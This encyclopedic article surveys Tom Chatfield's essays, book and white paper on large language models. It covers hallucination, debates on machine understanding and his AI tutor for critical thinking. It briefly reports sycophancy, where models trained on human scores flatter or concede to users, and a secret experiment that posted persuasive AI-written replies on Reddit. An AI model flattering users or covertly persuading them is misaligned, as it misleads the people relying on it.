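# Tom Chatfield's journalism and essays on large language models and ChatGPT

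## Chatfield's writing on AI since ChatGPT

Tom Chatfield (born 1980) is a British author, broadcaster and philosopher of technology. He earned a doctorate at St John's College, Oxford, and taught there before turning to writing and editing. His first book, *Fun Inc* (2010), was about the business and culture of video games. He then wrote several books on digital life for general readers, including *How to Thrive in the Digital Age* (2012) and *Netymology* (2013), on the stories behind a hundred words and symbols of the computer age. He has also written a thriller about the dark net, *This Is Gomorrah* (2019). According to Five Books' *Books by Tom Chatfield*, he has written a dozen books, which have appeared in more than thirty languages.

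Chatfield's earlier teaching and his column for BBC Future, the BBC's site for features on science and technology, both matter for what he later wrote about AI. The academic publisher Sage published his textbook *Critical Thinking* in 2017 and *How to Think* in 2021. A contributor to Five Books says that in *Critical Thinking*, Chatfield explains a point and then sets an exercise to check whether the reader has learned it. A podcast description on Bookmate, from the time when *Critical Thinking* came out, introduces him as a BBC columnist with a special interest in AI and in the psychology of how people deal with machines, so this interest predates ChatGPT by at least five years.

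In August 2023 Chatfield became chair of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), a British body that collects money due to writers when other people copy or reuse their work.

### What ChatGPT is and how a language model writes

The AI company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Users type a question or an instruction, and a large language model (LLM) writes the reply. Developers train an LLM on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer questions and carry out requests. LLMs are one kind of generative AI, a category of programs that produce text, images, sound or code.

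The first stage of training starts with web pages, books and other documents, which software splits into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For example, if the text so far is "She put the kettle on the" and the next word in the original document is "stove", the training software records an error of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave "stove". A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives one of about 4.6. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a large model, it repeats this over trillions of tokens.

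A language model's parameters come to encode rules of grammar and facts to the extent that these improve its predictions, without anyone entering them by hand. For example, a sentence about the capital of Peru is easier to continue if the parameters somehow encode that the capital is Lima. According to an article in Prospect, a British magazine, the model learns patterns from billions of online documents, and ChatGPT "simply predicts which words go together in plausible sentences".

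That fits the first stage well, but a second stage changes what the model predicts. After the first stage, a model will continue any text in a likely way, which often doesn't help someone who wants an answer. In the training documents, a question may well be followed by five more questions. Developers therefore train the model on examples of requests with good responses. They then let it produce many answers, have people or other software score them, and adjust the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. After this, the model's probabilities reflect both what people have written online and what the scorers rewarded.

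When someone uses the finished chatbot, the model computes probabilities for the first token of the reply. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. Developers can connect the model to a search engine or other tools, and many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer. But the basic loop has no separate step that checks whether a sentence is true.

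### The pieces in order of date

That missing step is the background to Chatfield's 2023 essay on hallucination, the usual name for a false or invented statement that a model presents as fluently as a true one. He used the subject to explain to general readers what kind of thing an LLM is. His ALCS appointment that summer gave him a second audience, professional authors, who have a more direct stake in how AI companies use books.

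Chatfield's next large work was *Wise Animals*, which Picador published in 2024. Shortly before publication, *We need a conception of the human-made world that acknowledges its continuities* set out the book's argument for a general audience. The piece appeared online on 19 February 2024 and is an extract from the introduction that Chatfield had already sent to his newsletter subscribers.

After the book came out, Intelligence Squared, which organises public debates and makes podcasts, hosted a conversation between Chatfield and Stephanie Hare, a researcher and broadcaster who wrote *Technology Is Not Neutral*. They discussed the long history of people and tools, and how people might fare in what the organisers called an "imminent AI-powered future". By May 2024 Chatfield had also been a guest on the podcast *45 Graus*. According to the directory Podchaser, he taught critical thinking to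 audiences from schools to corporate boardrooms and had recently designed an online course on it for the education arm of *The Economist*.

Chatfield also writes for *New Philosopher*, a philosophy magazine for non-specialists. His piece *Imaginary realities*, dated 27 October 2024, has an epigraph from the architect Frank Lloyd Wright about mistaking novelty for progress. It opens on a street in San Francisco, where Chatfield stops to stare at a passing car, then realises he is staring because the steering wheel is turning with nobody inside.

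Chatfield's newsletter, *How To Think*, is free and irregular. The Reletter directory lists sixteen issues in about five years, and Chatfield calls himself "wilfully infrequent" in one of them. The newsletter mostly covers personal subjects such as parenting and happiness, and AI comes up when Chatfield describes current work. In one issue, he mentions a new book in progress and a project to use LLMs "to enhance rather than erode skills like critical thinking". A later issue, from 2025, is titled "By definition, learning cannot be outsourced" and includes a picture from the family's kitchen wall, captioned "don't automate this". In it, Chatfield reports having spent six months on a white paper for Sage about AI and education and a prototype "cognitive co-pilot", an AI tutor for critical thinking.

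The white paper, published in 2025, is for teachers, universities and education policymakers. It contains Chatfield's most practical proposals on how students should use AI.

New Philosopher published Chatfield's *Memory machines*, an opinion piece for an issue on memory, on 23 October 2026. It opens with the question of whether machines, which have memory, also remember. Chatfield writes that human remembering is a creative act that alters what it brings back, and is not much like reading data from storage. This contrast fits a hard disk better than an LLM. An LLM can reproduce some passages word for word, but it keeps no library of its training documents and mostly generates new sentences from its parameters. If people and LLMs both reconstruct, the difference must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the emotion and the sense of past and future that Chatfield also includes in human memory.

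These pieces are essays, a book, interviews, newsletters and a commissioned paper, with no newspaper reports or columns among them. They don't all carry the same weight, because a podcast answer is a looser commitment than a paragraph in a book, and a publisher gave the white paper attention that nobody gave the newsletter.

### The argument of *Wise Animals*

*Wise Animals* sets out the view of technology that Chatfield's shorter pieces draw on. It covers the first tools, the taming of fire, reading, printing, the computer and AI. His literary agency, Janklow & Nesbit UK, writes in its summary of the book that people are "neither masters nor victims" of what they make.

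The introduction starts with a joke from a 1999 essay by the novelist Douglas Adams, who borrowed the computer scientist Bran Ferren's definition of technology as "stuff that doesn't work yet". Adams pointed out that nobody now thinks of a chair as technology, but people once hadn't worked out how many legs a chair should have. He predicted that people would stop noticing computers too. In the essay's title, he advised readers to stop worrying and love the internet.

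Chatfield accepts that people stop noticing a technology once it works, but he draws the opposite lesson. He argues that they also stop noticing the decisions that went into it, such as who profits and whose values it serves. They come to treat the arrangement they were born into as natural, and argue only about the newest gadget. Chatfield wants people to have "the right kind of worries", about values, incentives and ownership. He thinks it is good that his children can reach more knowledge than all of humanity had fifty years ago, but less good that they reach most of it through a handful of corporations.

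The central claim is that people and their tools have developed together. For example, on one well-known hypothesis, cooked food needs less chewing and digestion, so people who cooked could manage with smaller teeth and guts over many generations, and their descendants came to need fire in a way their ancestors had not. Chatfield quotes a line usually credited to the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, though McLuhan's friend John Culkin wrote it in 1967: "We shape our tools, and thereafter our tools shape us." On this view, human nature has never existed without technology, even when *Homo sapiens* appeared in Africa more than 300,000 years ago.

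According to the Janklow & Nesbit UK summary, a newborn today knows no more about computers than a Stone Age newborn knew about flint, and grows up by adapting to whatever tools are around. The tools adults use therefore partly shape how the next generation turns out. This is one reason Chatfield keeps returning to children and teaching in his writing on AI.

From here Chatfield argues against technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along a fixed path to which society can only adapt. Determinism has a cheerful form, in which machines will save humanity, and a gloomy one, in which they will condemn it. Both treat technology as a force outside people, with its own direction. If people and tools shape each other, Chatfield argues, there is no such outside force, and what happens next is "to a discomforting degree, up to us". The same reasoning counts against the idea that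 a tool is neutral until somebody uses it well or badly, since human purposes are in it from the start. (Hare's book title suggests that interviewer and guest agreed about this before the Intelligence Squared recording began.)

Chatfield's rejection of hype is also political. People who believe in a fixed path tend to look for individuals who seem to be leading the way. Chatfield objects to treating certain founders and companies as "avatars of destiny", because everyone else then gives up their own share of responsibility. Prospect's article on ChatGPT makes a compatible, practical argument. It contrasts people who recoil from a new technology in fear with those who probe it to find out where it breaks, and defends the second group as necessary if the technology is to change things for the better.

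Chatfield's history makes a good case that people and tools depend on each other, but it does not by itself show that people are free to choose what comes next. Two things can shape each other and still settle into a pattern that is hard to change. For example, cities grew up around cars, and cars sold because of how the cities were built, so a resident who dislikes the result can do little about it. Chatfield also needs to show that things could have gone differently and that enough people acting together can still change them. The introduction mostly asserts this rather than proving it, though it is plausible for much of what Chatfield discusses, such as who owns the platforms and what rules they follow.

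Among pessimists, the argument works only against fatalists, who think AI will ruin humanity whatever anyone does. Many people who fear advanced AI think disaster is likely unless developers and governments act differently, so they already accept that people have a choice. Answering them requires evidence about the systems themselves. Chatfield mentions in passing that machine superintelligences "hadn't entered the picture" at the time of writing. His argument relies on their absence, since "up to us" holds only while people keep control of the machines they build.

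### Chatfield's interests

Chatfield has a professional stake in several of the questions he writes about. He chairs ALCS, whose purpose is to get authors paid, and as the author of a dozen books he is among those who would gain if AI companies had to pay authors for training on their work. These roles also give him detailed knowledge of the dispute over payment.

Sage publishes Chatfield's critical thinking textbooks, commissioned and published the white paper, and is a partner in the AI tutor he is developing with Timo Hannay and City St George's, University of London. Sage and Chatfield therefore both have a commercial interest in his claims that critical thinking matters more in an age of AI and that a well-designed AI tool could help teach it. The claims may still be right, but the evidence for them should come from trials run by people with no commercial interest in the results.

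The Bookmate description, written years before ChatGPT, lists Google, Coca-Cola and *Time Out* among the firms Chatfield had consulted for. Google is now one of the main developers of LLMs, so it is one of the companies from which authors' bodies such as ALCS seek payment.

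## What language models are and whether they understand

In April 2023 Chatfield typed "Who is Tom Chatfield?" into Bard, a chatbot that Google had recently opened to the public and has since replaced with its Gemini models. The answer began with accurate statements about him and then, in the same matter-of-fact tone, described a podcast that did not exist. *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says ‘hallucination problems’ still plague A.I. tech* (Daniel, 2023) reported that month that the head of Google did not know why chatbots made things up. Researchers now have a fairly good explanation.

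### Why the invented podcast sounded true

The table shows a model's predictions at three points in a short biography of Chatfield. The probabilities are made up, and whole words stand in for tokens.

| Text so far | Made-up probabilities for the next word | Word picked |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Chatfield is a British | author 0.62, writer 0.28, philosopher 0.07 | author |
| He also hosts a | podcast 0.75, radio 0.10, monthly 0.04 | podcast |
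| He also hosts a podcast called | The 0.09, Digital 0.06, Future 0.05, thousands of others | Digital |

In the first row, a few words have most of the probability, and all of them are true, because many training documents describe Chatfield as an author. The problem starts just before the second row, when the program picks "hosts" to follow "He also". This is reasonable, since many people who write about technology host podcasts. But the next words must be a title, and the model has none to reproduce. The probability is therefore divided among many words that often appear in titles, and the program still picks one.

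Readers see only the words the model picked, not that "author" had a probability of 0.62 and "Digital" one of 0.06. Both words appear in confident sentences because people write biographies that way. Printing the probabilities would be of limited help. A true sentence can start in many ways, so its first word may also have a low probability.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025) trace the models' errors to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They argue that generating text word by word does not explain the errors, since people also speak one word at a time. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

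Their proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors, where half the statements are true and half are random errors. Any model that assigns probabilities to text can also do this sorting, if one counts a statement as valid whenever its probability exceeds a certain threshold. The proof then shows that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − (valid statements ÷ erroneous statements) − δ

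where δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match real frequencies, and is usually small after the first stage of training. For birthdays the middle term is also tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the model never saw someone's birthday, it can sort true dates from false ones no better than a coin toss. The sorting error is then close to one half, and the writing error close to 100%.

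The same approach gives an estimate of how common such cases are. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Similarly, a naturalist who keeps finding species only once can infer that many others remain unseen. Chatfield was a likely subject of such errors because his public record was large enough for a model to learn his profession, but too small for it to learn everything he has and hasn't done. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also reports that models are most overconfident about rarely mentioned subjects.

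The second stage of training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but developers have mostly rewarded guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would earn 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, and guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above one half. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) made this case again in the journal *Nature*.

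Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every LLM must hallucinate on some inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. These positions are closer than they sound, because a model that can't answer every question correctly can still avoid making things up by declining when it is unsure.

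### How often models hallucinate now

Models have improved a great deal at this. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers but not refusals. A score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones, and 100 is the maximum. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* then reported that four of 40 models had positive scores, the highest being 13 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. By late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, even though the company had since removed questions that had become too easy.

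Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the benchmark, at 4%. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals, not the share of all answers that are false. For example, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, declines 38 and gets 2 wrong has a rate of 2 in 40, or 5%. A different model, Claude Fable 5.1, has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

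Bard's podcast therefore illustrates the mechanism well, but it is a poor guide to how often chatbots make things up in late 2026. Chatfield's general point that fluency is no evidence of truth still holds despite the improvement. Rarer errors may even be harder to catch, because readers get out of the habit of checking.

### AI as a cultural technology

Chatfield takes his account of what an LLM is largely from the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the political scientist Henry Farrell. They regard AI as a cultural technology, a tool, like writing or print, that lets people use what others know. In his 2025 white paper for Sage, *AI and the Future of Pedagogy*, Chatfield follows Gopnik in placing AI in a line with libraries, the internet and "even language itself". On this view, AI is neither miraculous nor unprecedented.

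A library can be very useful without having opinions, and it lacks whatever people didn't write or nobody kept. The same is true of a model's training text. In the interview *Critical Thinking in the Age of AI*, Chatfield expects a model trained mainly on English to be very good on protein research and perhaps poor on local cultural concerns in Tamil. The comparison with print raises the right practical questions about who selects the texts, who corrects the errors and who gets paid.

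But a library doesn't write a new book when a reader asks for one. Gopnik's own research addresses this difference. In *Transmission versus Truth, Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), which the white paper cites, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik asked children, adults and language models to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. A ruler is more closely associated with a compass, but a teapot with a round base can be used to trace a circle. Children chose the useful object more often than the models did. The researchers concluded that models are good at passing on what people already know and weak at discovering something new, though they qualified this with "(yet)" in the subtitle.

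That "yet" has since become important. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with a formal version in Lean, a proof-checking program. The conjecture concerns puzzles made of many rules, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It states that if P differs from NP, as most computer scientists assume, no efficient method can tell puzzles in which almost all the rules can be satisfied at once from those in which hardly any can. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

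A defender of the cultural-technology view can point out that the model learned its mathematics from human papers, but so did Moshkovitz. The better reply is that people chose the problem. Chatfield says that an LLM can answer almost any question but cannot tell him which ones are worth asking, and the proof doesn't contradict this, since Subhash Khot had posed the conjecture in 2002. Still, the construction was not in any library. In an interview with Nautilus, the neuroscientist Chris Summerfield described AI as the first non-human agent that can generate new knowledge. "Cultural technology" still describes well where a model's abilities come from, but it no longer describes a limit on what they can produce.

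### Information and knowledge

Chatfield's shortest statement about LLMs is "It has information, but it doesn't have knowledge," from *A Box Unlocked, Not A Box Ticked* (2025), a Social Science Space interview about the white paper. He does not define "information" or "knowledge" in the interview, and whether he is right depends on what knowledge requires.

Understanding a subject might require the practical ability to combine facts to answer a new question, and to tell what one knows from what one doesn't. A phone directory can do neither. If this is what understanding requires, the evidence is now mostly against Chatfield. Some of the best evidence comes from interpretability research, which examines the numbers inside a model while it works.

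Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could then read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new one. So the model had built something like a board and was using it to predict moves, rather than only storing common sequences.

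In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found comparable structure in a commercial model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented "Texas" before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". They also found that the model declines questions by default, and that familiar names suppress the activity behind this default. When a name is familiar but the model lacks facts about it, the model may invent them. The researchers studied a different model from Bard, but their description fits the case of the moderately well-known author and his nonexistent podcast.

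Kalai and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that a model's internal activity contains signals about whether its answer is accurate. This weakens the claim that a model has no way to distinguish accurate answers from invented ones. Such signals are often present, but training has not taught the model to use them well.

Other philosophers and scientists require more than this before they will speak of knowledge. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, discussing Summerfield's work, points out that the words "knowing" and "understanding" apply to minds, not to libraries or most other cultural technologies. In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs attribute human-like text to patterns in human language use. They see no need to suppose that the machine understands the text, since the meaning readers find in it comes from people.

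The essay *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* takes the opposite side, holding that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". It argues that if a system passes every test of understanding anyone can devise, denying that it understands has no checkable consequences. This is a fair challenge to people who keep changing the standard. But the argument is less decisive than it looks, because researchers can also test how a system arrives at its answers, and two systems that give the same answers may arrive at them differently. The Othello and Dallas experiments are tests of this kind, and the models did fairly well on them.

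Current models most plausibly understand some things in the practical sense, though unevenly, and whether they are conscious of what they understand remains open. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, discussed the question of understanding in Quanta Magazine's *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?* (2025), which calls it "hotly debated". Chatfield's sentence is defensible if knowledge requires a conscious knower, but it has held up poorly as a prediction about what models will fail to do.

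### Tacit knowledge and the average of the internet

In the Social Science Space interview, Chatfield describes LLMs as badly lacking in tacit knowledge, the know-how and sense of context that people have but haven't put into words. His examples are common sense, empathy and social context.

A model that learns from words can still learn things nobody has put into words, because people's writing shows a great deal without stating it. Most English speakers cannot give the rule that makes "big red ball" sound right and "red big ball" sound wrong, yet they follow it in millions of sentences, and a language model learns it from those. Models probably learn much of common sense and good manners the same way.

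Bodily experience is a stronger example. In *What myths are we telling ourselves about technology?*, an episode of the podcast The Examined Life, Chatfield observed that little of the data people collect captures the smell of new-mown grass or the crunch of a street underfoot. A model can describe these sensations without ever having encountered them. He goes too far in *Critical Thinking in the Age of AI* when he says that an LLM has no sensory access to the world, because many models now take in images and sound. He himself told Social Science Space that machines can increasingly "see".

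His other evidence comes from building an AI tutor. He had to write a lean version of the course material for people and a much longer one for the LLM, full of warnings and notes on teaching intent. This shows that the model lacked information about his intentions, but a newly hired tutor would have lacked it too. The number of notes a good human teacher could have done without would be better evidence.

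Without such notes, Chatfield says, an LLM "reverts to the probabilistic mean of the internet". He is right that models fall back on what is common in their training text, and they sometimes do so even when the context is clear. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a 2023 finding that models asked whether a conclusion follows from a premise may neglect the premise and answer based on whether the conclusion appeared in their training text. Chatfield adds, in Orange's *AI could lead to a massive pollution of the world’s data*, that AI output may degrade the text available for training.

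"Mean" is the wrong word, though, because a model estimates what is likely to come next in a particular text rather than averaging everything it has read. A question phrased like an expert's makes an expert's answer more likely. The second stage of training also moves the model's default style a long way from that of the typical web page, which is not a patient, well-organised reply in complete paragraphs. Chatfield's worry is stronger as a worry about sameness, since millions of people who ask a few models vague questions will get similar answers.

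### Caring and having a stake

The white paper's strongest sentence about LLMs is "An LLM has no stake in a conversation and no mind to change." Having a stake ordinarily means that you can gain or lose depending on how things turn out. Chatfield can lose readers, friends or a lawsuit if he publishes a false biography of someone, but Bard lost nothing when it invented the podcast.

Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* makes a related point using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who pay attention to the truth in order to hide it, and bullshitters, who don't care what is true. The article concludes that chatbots are "bullshit machines" because they cannot care. This confuses caring about the truth with responding to it. A developer can train a model so that its answers depend heavily on whether they are true, and falling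 hallucination rates suggest that developers have partly done so. Such a model's behaviour is no longer indifferent to truth, though the model still may not care about anything, just as a thermostat responds to temperature without caring about it.

For the same reason, neither the mathematics nor the interpretability results bear on Chatfield's claim about stakes. They are evidence about ability, and a chess program can beat every human player without having any stake in the game. Showing that an AI system had a stake would require evidence that it has interests, so that things can go well or badly for it. Philosophers disagree about what would count as such evidence, and Chatfield asserts without argument that there is none. He may well be right about present chatbots, but the way they make mistakes doesn't show that he is.

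Chatfield's claim that a model has "no mind to change" is easier to dispute. A good argument from a user alters the model's probabilities, and the model often corrects its answer. Bad arguments can also sway it, partly because of how it is trained. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that human scorers tend to prefer responses that agree with them, and training on their scores therefore rewards agreeing with the user. Chatfield describes this well when he writes that an LLM will flatter or concede in line with its training. He also complains that the context vanishes when the chat window closes, but that depends on the product, and his own tutor keeps a record of what each student has struggled with.

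### Taking fluency for empathy

Chatfield told Social Science Space that when a machine uses language as fluently as a human, it is "incredibly hard" for people not to assume human-like empathy, interest and compassion behind it. This is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human feelings, intentions or understanding to something that may lack them. On The Examined Life, he compared this tendency to the myth of Pygmalion, the sculptor who falls in love with his own statue.

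Advances in AI don't weaken this claim and probably strengthen it. In *Altering our language can help us deal with the intelligence of chatbots*, Brogan quotes an explanation from research at Imperial College London: "Our social brains are always looking for connection." Chatfield also recounts an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written replies on a Reddit debating forum for four months without anyone on the forum noticing. The experiment shows how easily fluent text passes for a person's, but the users had no reason to suspect a machine, so it is weak evidence about people who know they are talking to one.

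In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that mostly turned a user's statements back into questions. His secretary had watched him build it and knew it was a program, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. ELIZA was barely fluent, which suggests that people need less than Chatfield supposes to start treating a machine as a confidant. It may be enough that something answers and seems to attend to them. The case also casts doubt on part of his remedy. He wants his tutor to make it obvious to students that it is artificial, but Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to talk to ELIZA in private even though she knew it was a program.

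## Using AI without losing the skill to judge it

A chatbot's answer is of limited use to someone who can't tell whether it is good. In his white paper for Sage, Chatfield bases his advice to universities on two claims. The first is that using AI well takes expertise, because people have to know what to ask, recognise a doubtful answer and know how to check it. The second is that careless use keeps people from acquiring that expertise, because a chatbot can complete many of the exercises that build it. Students can now "simulate knowledge and understanding of almost any topic while possessing neither".

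If both claims are right, AI is most helpful to people who learned their subject without it. Chatfield, for example, used Gemini, Claude and GPT-5 as "thinking partners" for the white paper, but he had been writing books about technology for fifteen years and could tell a good objection from a poor one. A first-year student who does the same has much less knowledge to judge the replies by.

The second claim depends on what exercises are for. Children at primary school write stories to become literate, not because the world needs more stories, so a machine that wrote the stories for them would defeat the purpose.

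Chatfield does not conclude that universities should ban AI. He cites a December 2024 survey in which 92% of British undergraduates said they used it, and he considers detection software unreliable. He told Social Science Space that his colleague Timo Hannay worries that avoiding AI would produce doctors and lawyers who are entirely self-taught in a tool they use every day.

### Scaffolds, crutches and useful friction

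Chatfield distinguishes between using a tool as a scaffold and using the same tool as a crutch. A scaffold lets students do something they could not yet do alone, and the teacher gradually withdraws it as they improve, whereas a crutch keeps the ability from developing. For a statistics student, three hints per problem in the first week and none by the sixth would be a scaffold, while a finished solution every week would probably be a crutch. A single session may look much the same in both cases, so the reliable way to tell them apart is to test what the student can do without help.

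In the Social Science Space interview, Chatfield says that the right kinds of friction and difficulty are "synonymous with building knowledge and understanding". This is a little too strong, since a lot of difficulty teaches nothing. The white paper recommends worked examples, which make a task easier so that students can concentrate on the reasoning. Friction is useful when it makes students practise the skill they are trying to learn. Struggling to decipher old handwriting teaches a history student something in a course on old documents, but mostly wastes time in a course on the causes of a war.

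Outside the classroom, people also have to decide which tools to rely on. Chatfield borrows the phrase "extended cognitive hygiene" from the philosopher Andy Clark, who thinks that notebooks, phones and other tools can become part of a person's mind. If so, choosing a tool is partly choosing how to think, so Clark wants people and institutions to examine the tools they use. For example, someone might let software remember appointments but form their own opinion of a job candidate before asking a chatbot. Chatfield favours such care partly because search results are already full of adverts and sponsored links, and a chatbot that returns one "right" answer could hide the same commercial influences.

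### The cognitive co-pilot

Chatfield is developing an AI tutor that is meant to serve as a scaffold. He and his partners first turned his critical thinking textbook into a knowledge base, a version of the text organised for an LLM to consult, which also supplies the syllabus. Students can start anywhere and tell the program their level, field and interests. The program explains an idea briefly, then asks the student to explain it back or apply it. If the reply is wrong or shallow, the program returns to the material, explains it another way and asks again. Under an instruction that Chatfield calls a "mastery gate", the LLM must not let students move on until they have shown understanding. Someone who struggled with deductive reasoning last week may get more questions about it this week.

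The gate works only if the LLM can recognise understanding, and two sample dialogues in the white paper help to judge whether it can. In the first, Chatfield plays a psychology student learning about heuristics, or mental shortcuts. The program gives the example of judging a restaurant by how busy it is and asks for another. When he says he isn't sure, it explains again and adds the example of assuming that a popular product is good. He then says he bought a computer because he trusts the brand, and asks what this has to do with his course. The program replies "Great example!", explains why trusting a brand is a heuristic, and asks how knowing about heuristics changes his view of another such case. He says he guesses he trusts his tutor because the tutor is an expert. The program confirms that this is also a heuristic and again explains why.

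The program responds to his confusion and keeps asking questions rather than just praising him, but it barely tests his understanding. Both his examples closely follow the ones it gave him, and each time it gives the explanation he should have given. He never says how heuristics change his view, and it doesn't ask again. A student who had learned only that trusting something is a heuristic would have done just as well. It would have been better to ask whether comparing five laptops on price, memory and battery life is a heuristic, or when trusting a brand would mislead a buyer.

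The second dialogue, on valid arguments, is a better test at first. Chatfield argues that all LLMs sometimes hallucinate, so this one always does, and he calls the argument valid. The program correctly rejects it, but then writes out the valid version. Chatfield replaces "LLMs" with "humans" and "hallucinate" with "get stuff wrong", and the program responds "Well done!" He could have done this without knowing what validity is. In his own summary of research on earlier tutoring software, Chatfield writes that the best systems give hints instead of solutions, but here the program gave the solution. Both dialogues date from June 2025, so a later version may well do better.

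The co-pilot also writes notes and summaries on request. This is convenient, but the white paper cites research finding that taking notes by hand helps people remember and understand. A student who has the co-pilot write all their notes may be using this feature as a crutch.

Chatfield also suggests that a transcript of such a dialogue could replace some exams, since it records how a student reasons. He says this "sidesteps the authentication problem", but it doesn't when students work unsupervised, because they can paste each of the tutor's questions into another chatbot and paste the answers back.

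The white paper's evidence that the tutor works comes from two workshops run by Chatfield and Hannay. In November 2024, twelve students and two faculty members tried an early version. They rated its effectiveness at 7.6 out of 10 on average, and all wanted to stay involved. Eleven academic staff attended the second workshop in May 2025. They liked the tutor's potential for personalised teaching but were concerned about how challenging it was and whether it assessed students rigorously.

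Neither workshop measured learning. Ratings show whether people liked the tutor and expected it to help, but a tutor that accepts most answers may be more pleasant to use than one that finds the gaps in them. The workshops were more useful for finding out what students want. Most of the students already used tools like ChatGPT to digest course materials they found badly designed or overwhelming. They mainly wanted help with the amount of information, while the staff cared more about depth.

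### Assignments that make students judge the AI

Chatfield also recommends two assignments that need no special software. Christopher Jimenez, a literature scholar, designed the first in 2023. Students answer six questions about their lives and give the answers to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They ask it to guess their age, race, religion, social class and other traits, and to give its reasons and level of confidence. They then discuss the guesses in class and write about the biases these suggest.

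This is a clever way around the problem that beginners can't judge an AI's answers. All students are experts on themselves, so they can see at once where a confident guess about them is wrong. The model's stated reasons are less reliable evidence, because they are also generated text and may not describe how it reached the guess.

The second assignment comes from Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School. Teams of students use an LLM to develop a business plan, then hand in the plan with their prompts and the LLM's responses. They also explain which of its ideas they kept, changed or rejected, and whether they found any hallucinations. This shows a teacher whether a student questioned the model or just accepted its first answer. But a chatbot can also write a convincing explanation. Oral exams, which Chatfield suggests, would help because a student who really rejected an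 idea should be able to say why.

These assignments fit the goal of the white paper's last part, using AI to "raise the cognitive bar". Chatfield wants students to use it as a sparring partner that finds the weak points in their arguments. His best example is chess, where programs that beat every human have helped players improve. He is less convincing about the secret experiment on Reddit, in which AI-written replies changed people's minds 17% to 18% of the time, against about 3% for human contributors. Chatfield follows the neuroscientist David Eagleman, who thinks the bots simply made better arguments, and suggests that this was perhaps less manipulation than "elevation". But the experiment measured persuasion, so it doesn't show that the new opinions were more accurate or that anyone became better at reasoning.

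Chatfield's other final recommendations are to give teachers the time and support to design how their courses use AI, and to keep asking what values a university shows through its use of AI. He hopes that AI will take over routine work and free teachers for discussion, which is plausible but has risks. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) reported on a randomised trial in which AI-assisted teaching left students less motivated and could undermine their learning.

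### What trials of AI tutors found

Three large randomised trials published in 2026 provide a better test than the workshops. They report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone, found that an AI tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 SD in eight weeks, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) found gains of 0.06 to 0.08 SD per school year in 18 Tennessee middle schools. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, found that access to a tutor at the University of Maryland lowered final grades by 0.37 SD among sections of the same course.

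| Trial | How the tutor responded | How students came to use it | How much they used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Sierra Leone | Guiding questions in 76% of messages, direct solutions in 2% | Teachers built it into lessons, and pupils worked in pairs | 69% of pupils reached the planned 12 hours |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Hints and questions, with answers withheld | Pupils could open it during daily maths practice | The median pupil wrote to it in 17% of exercise sessions that included a mistake |
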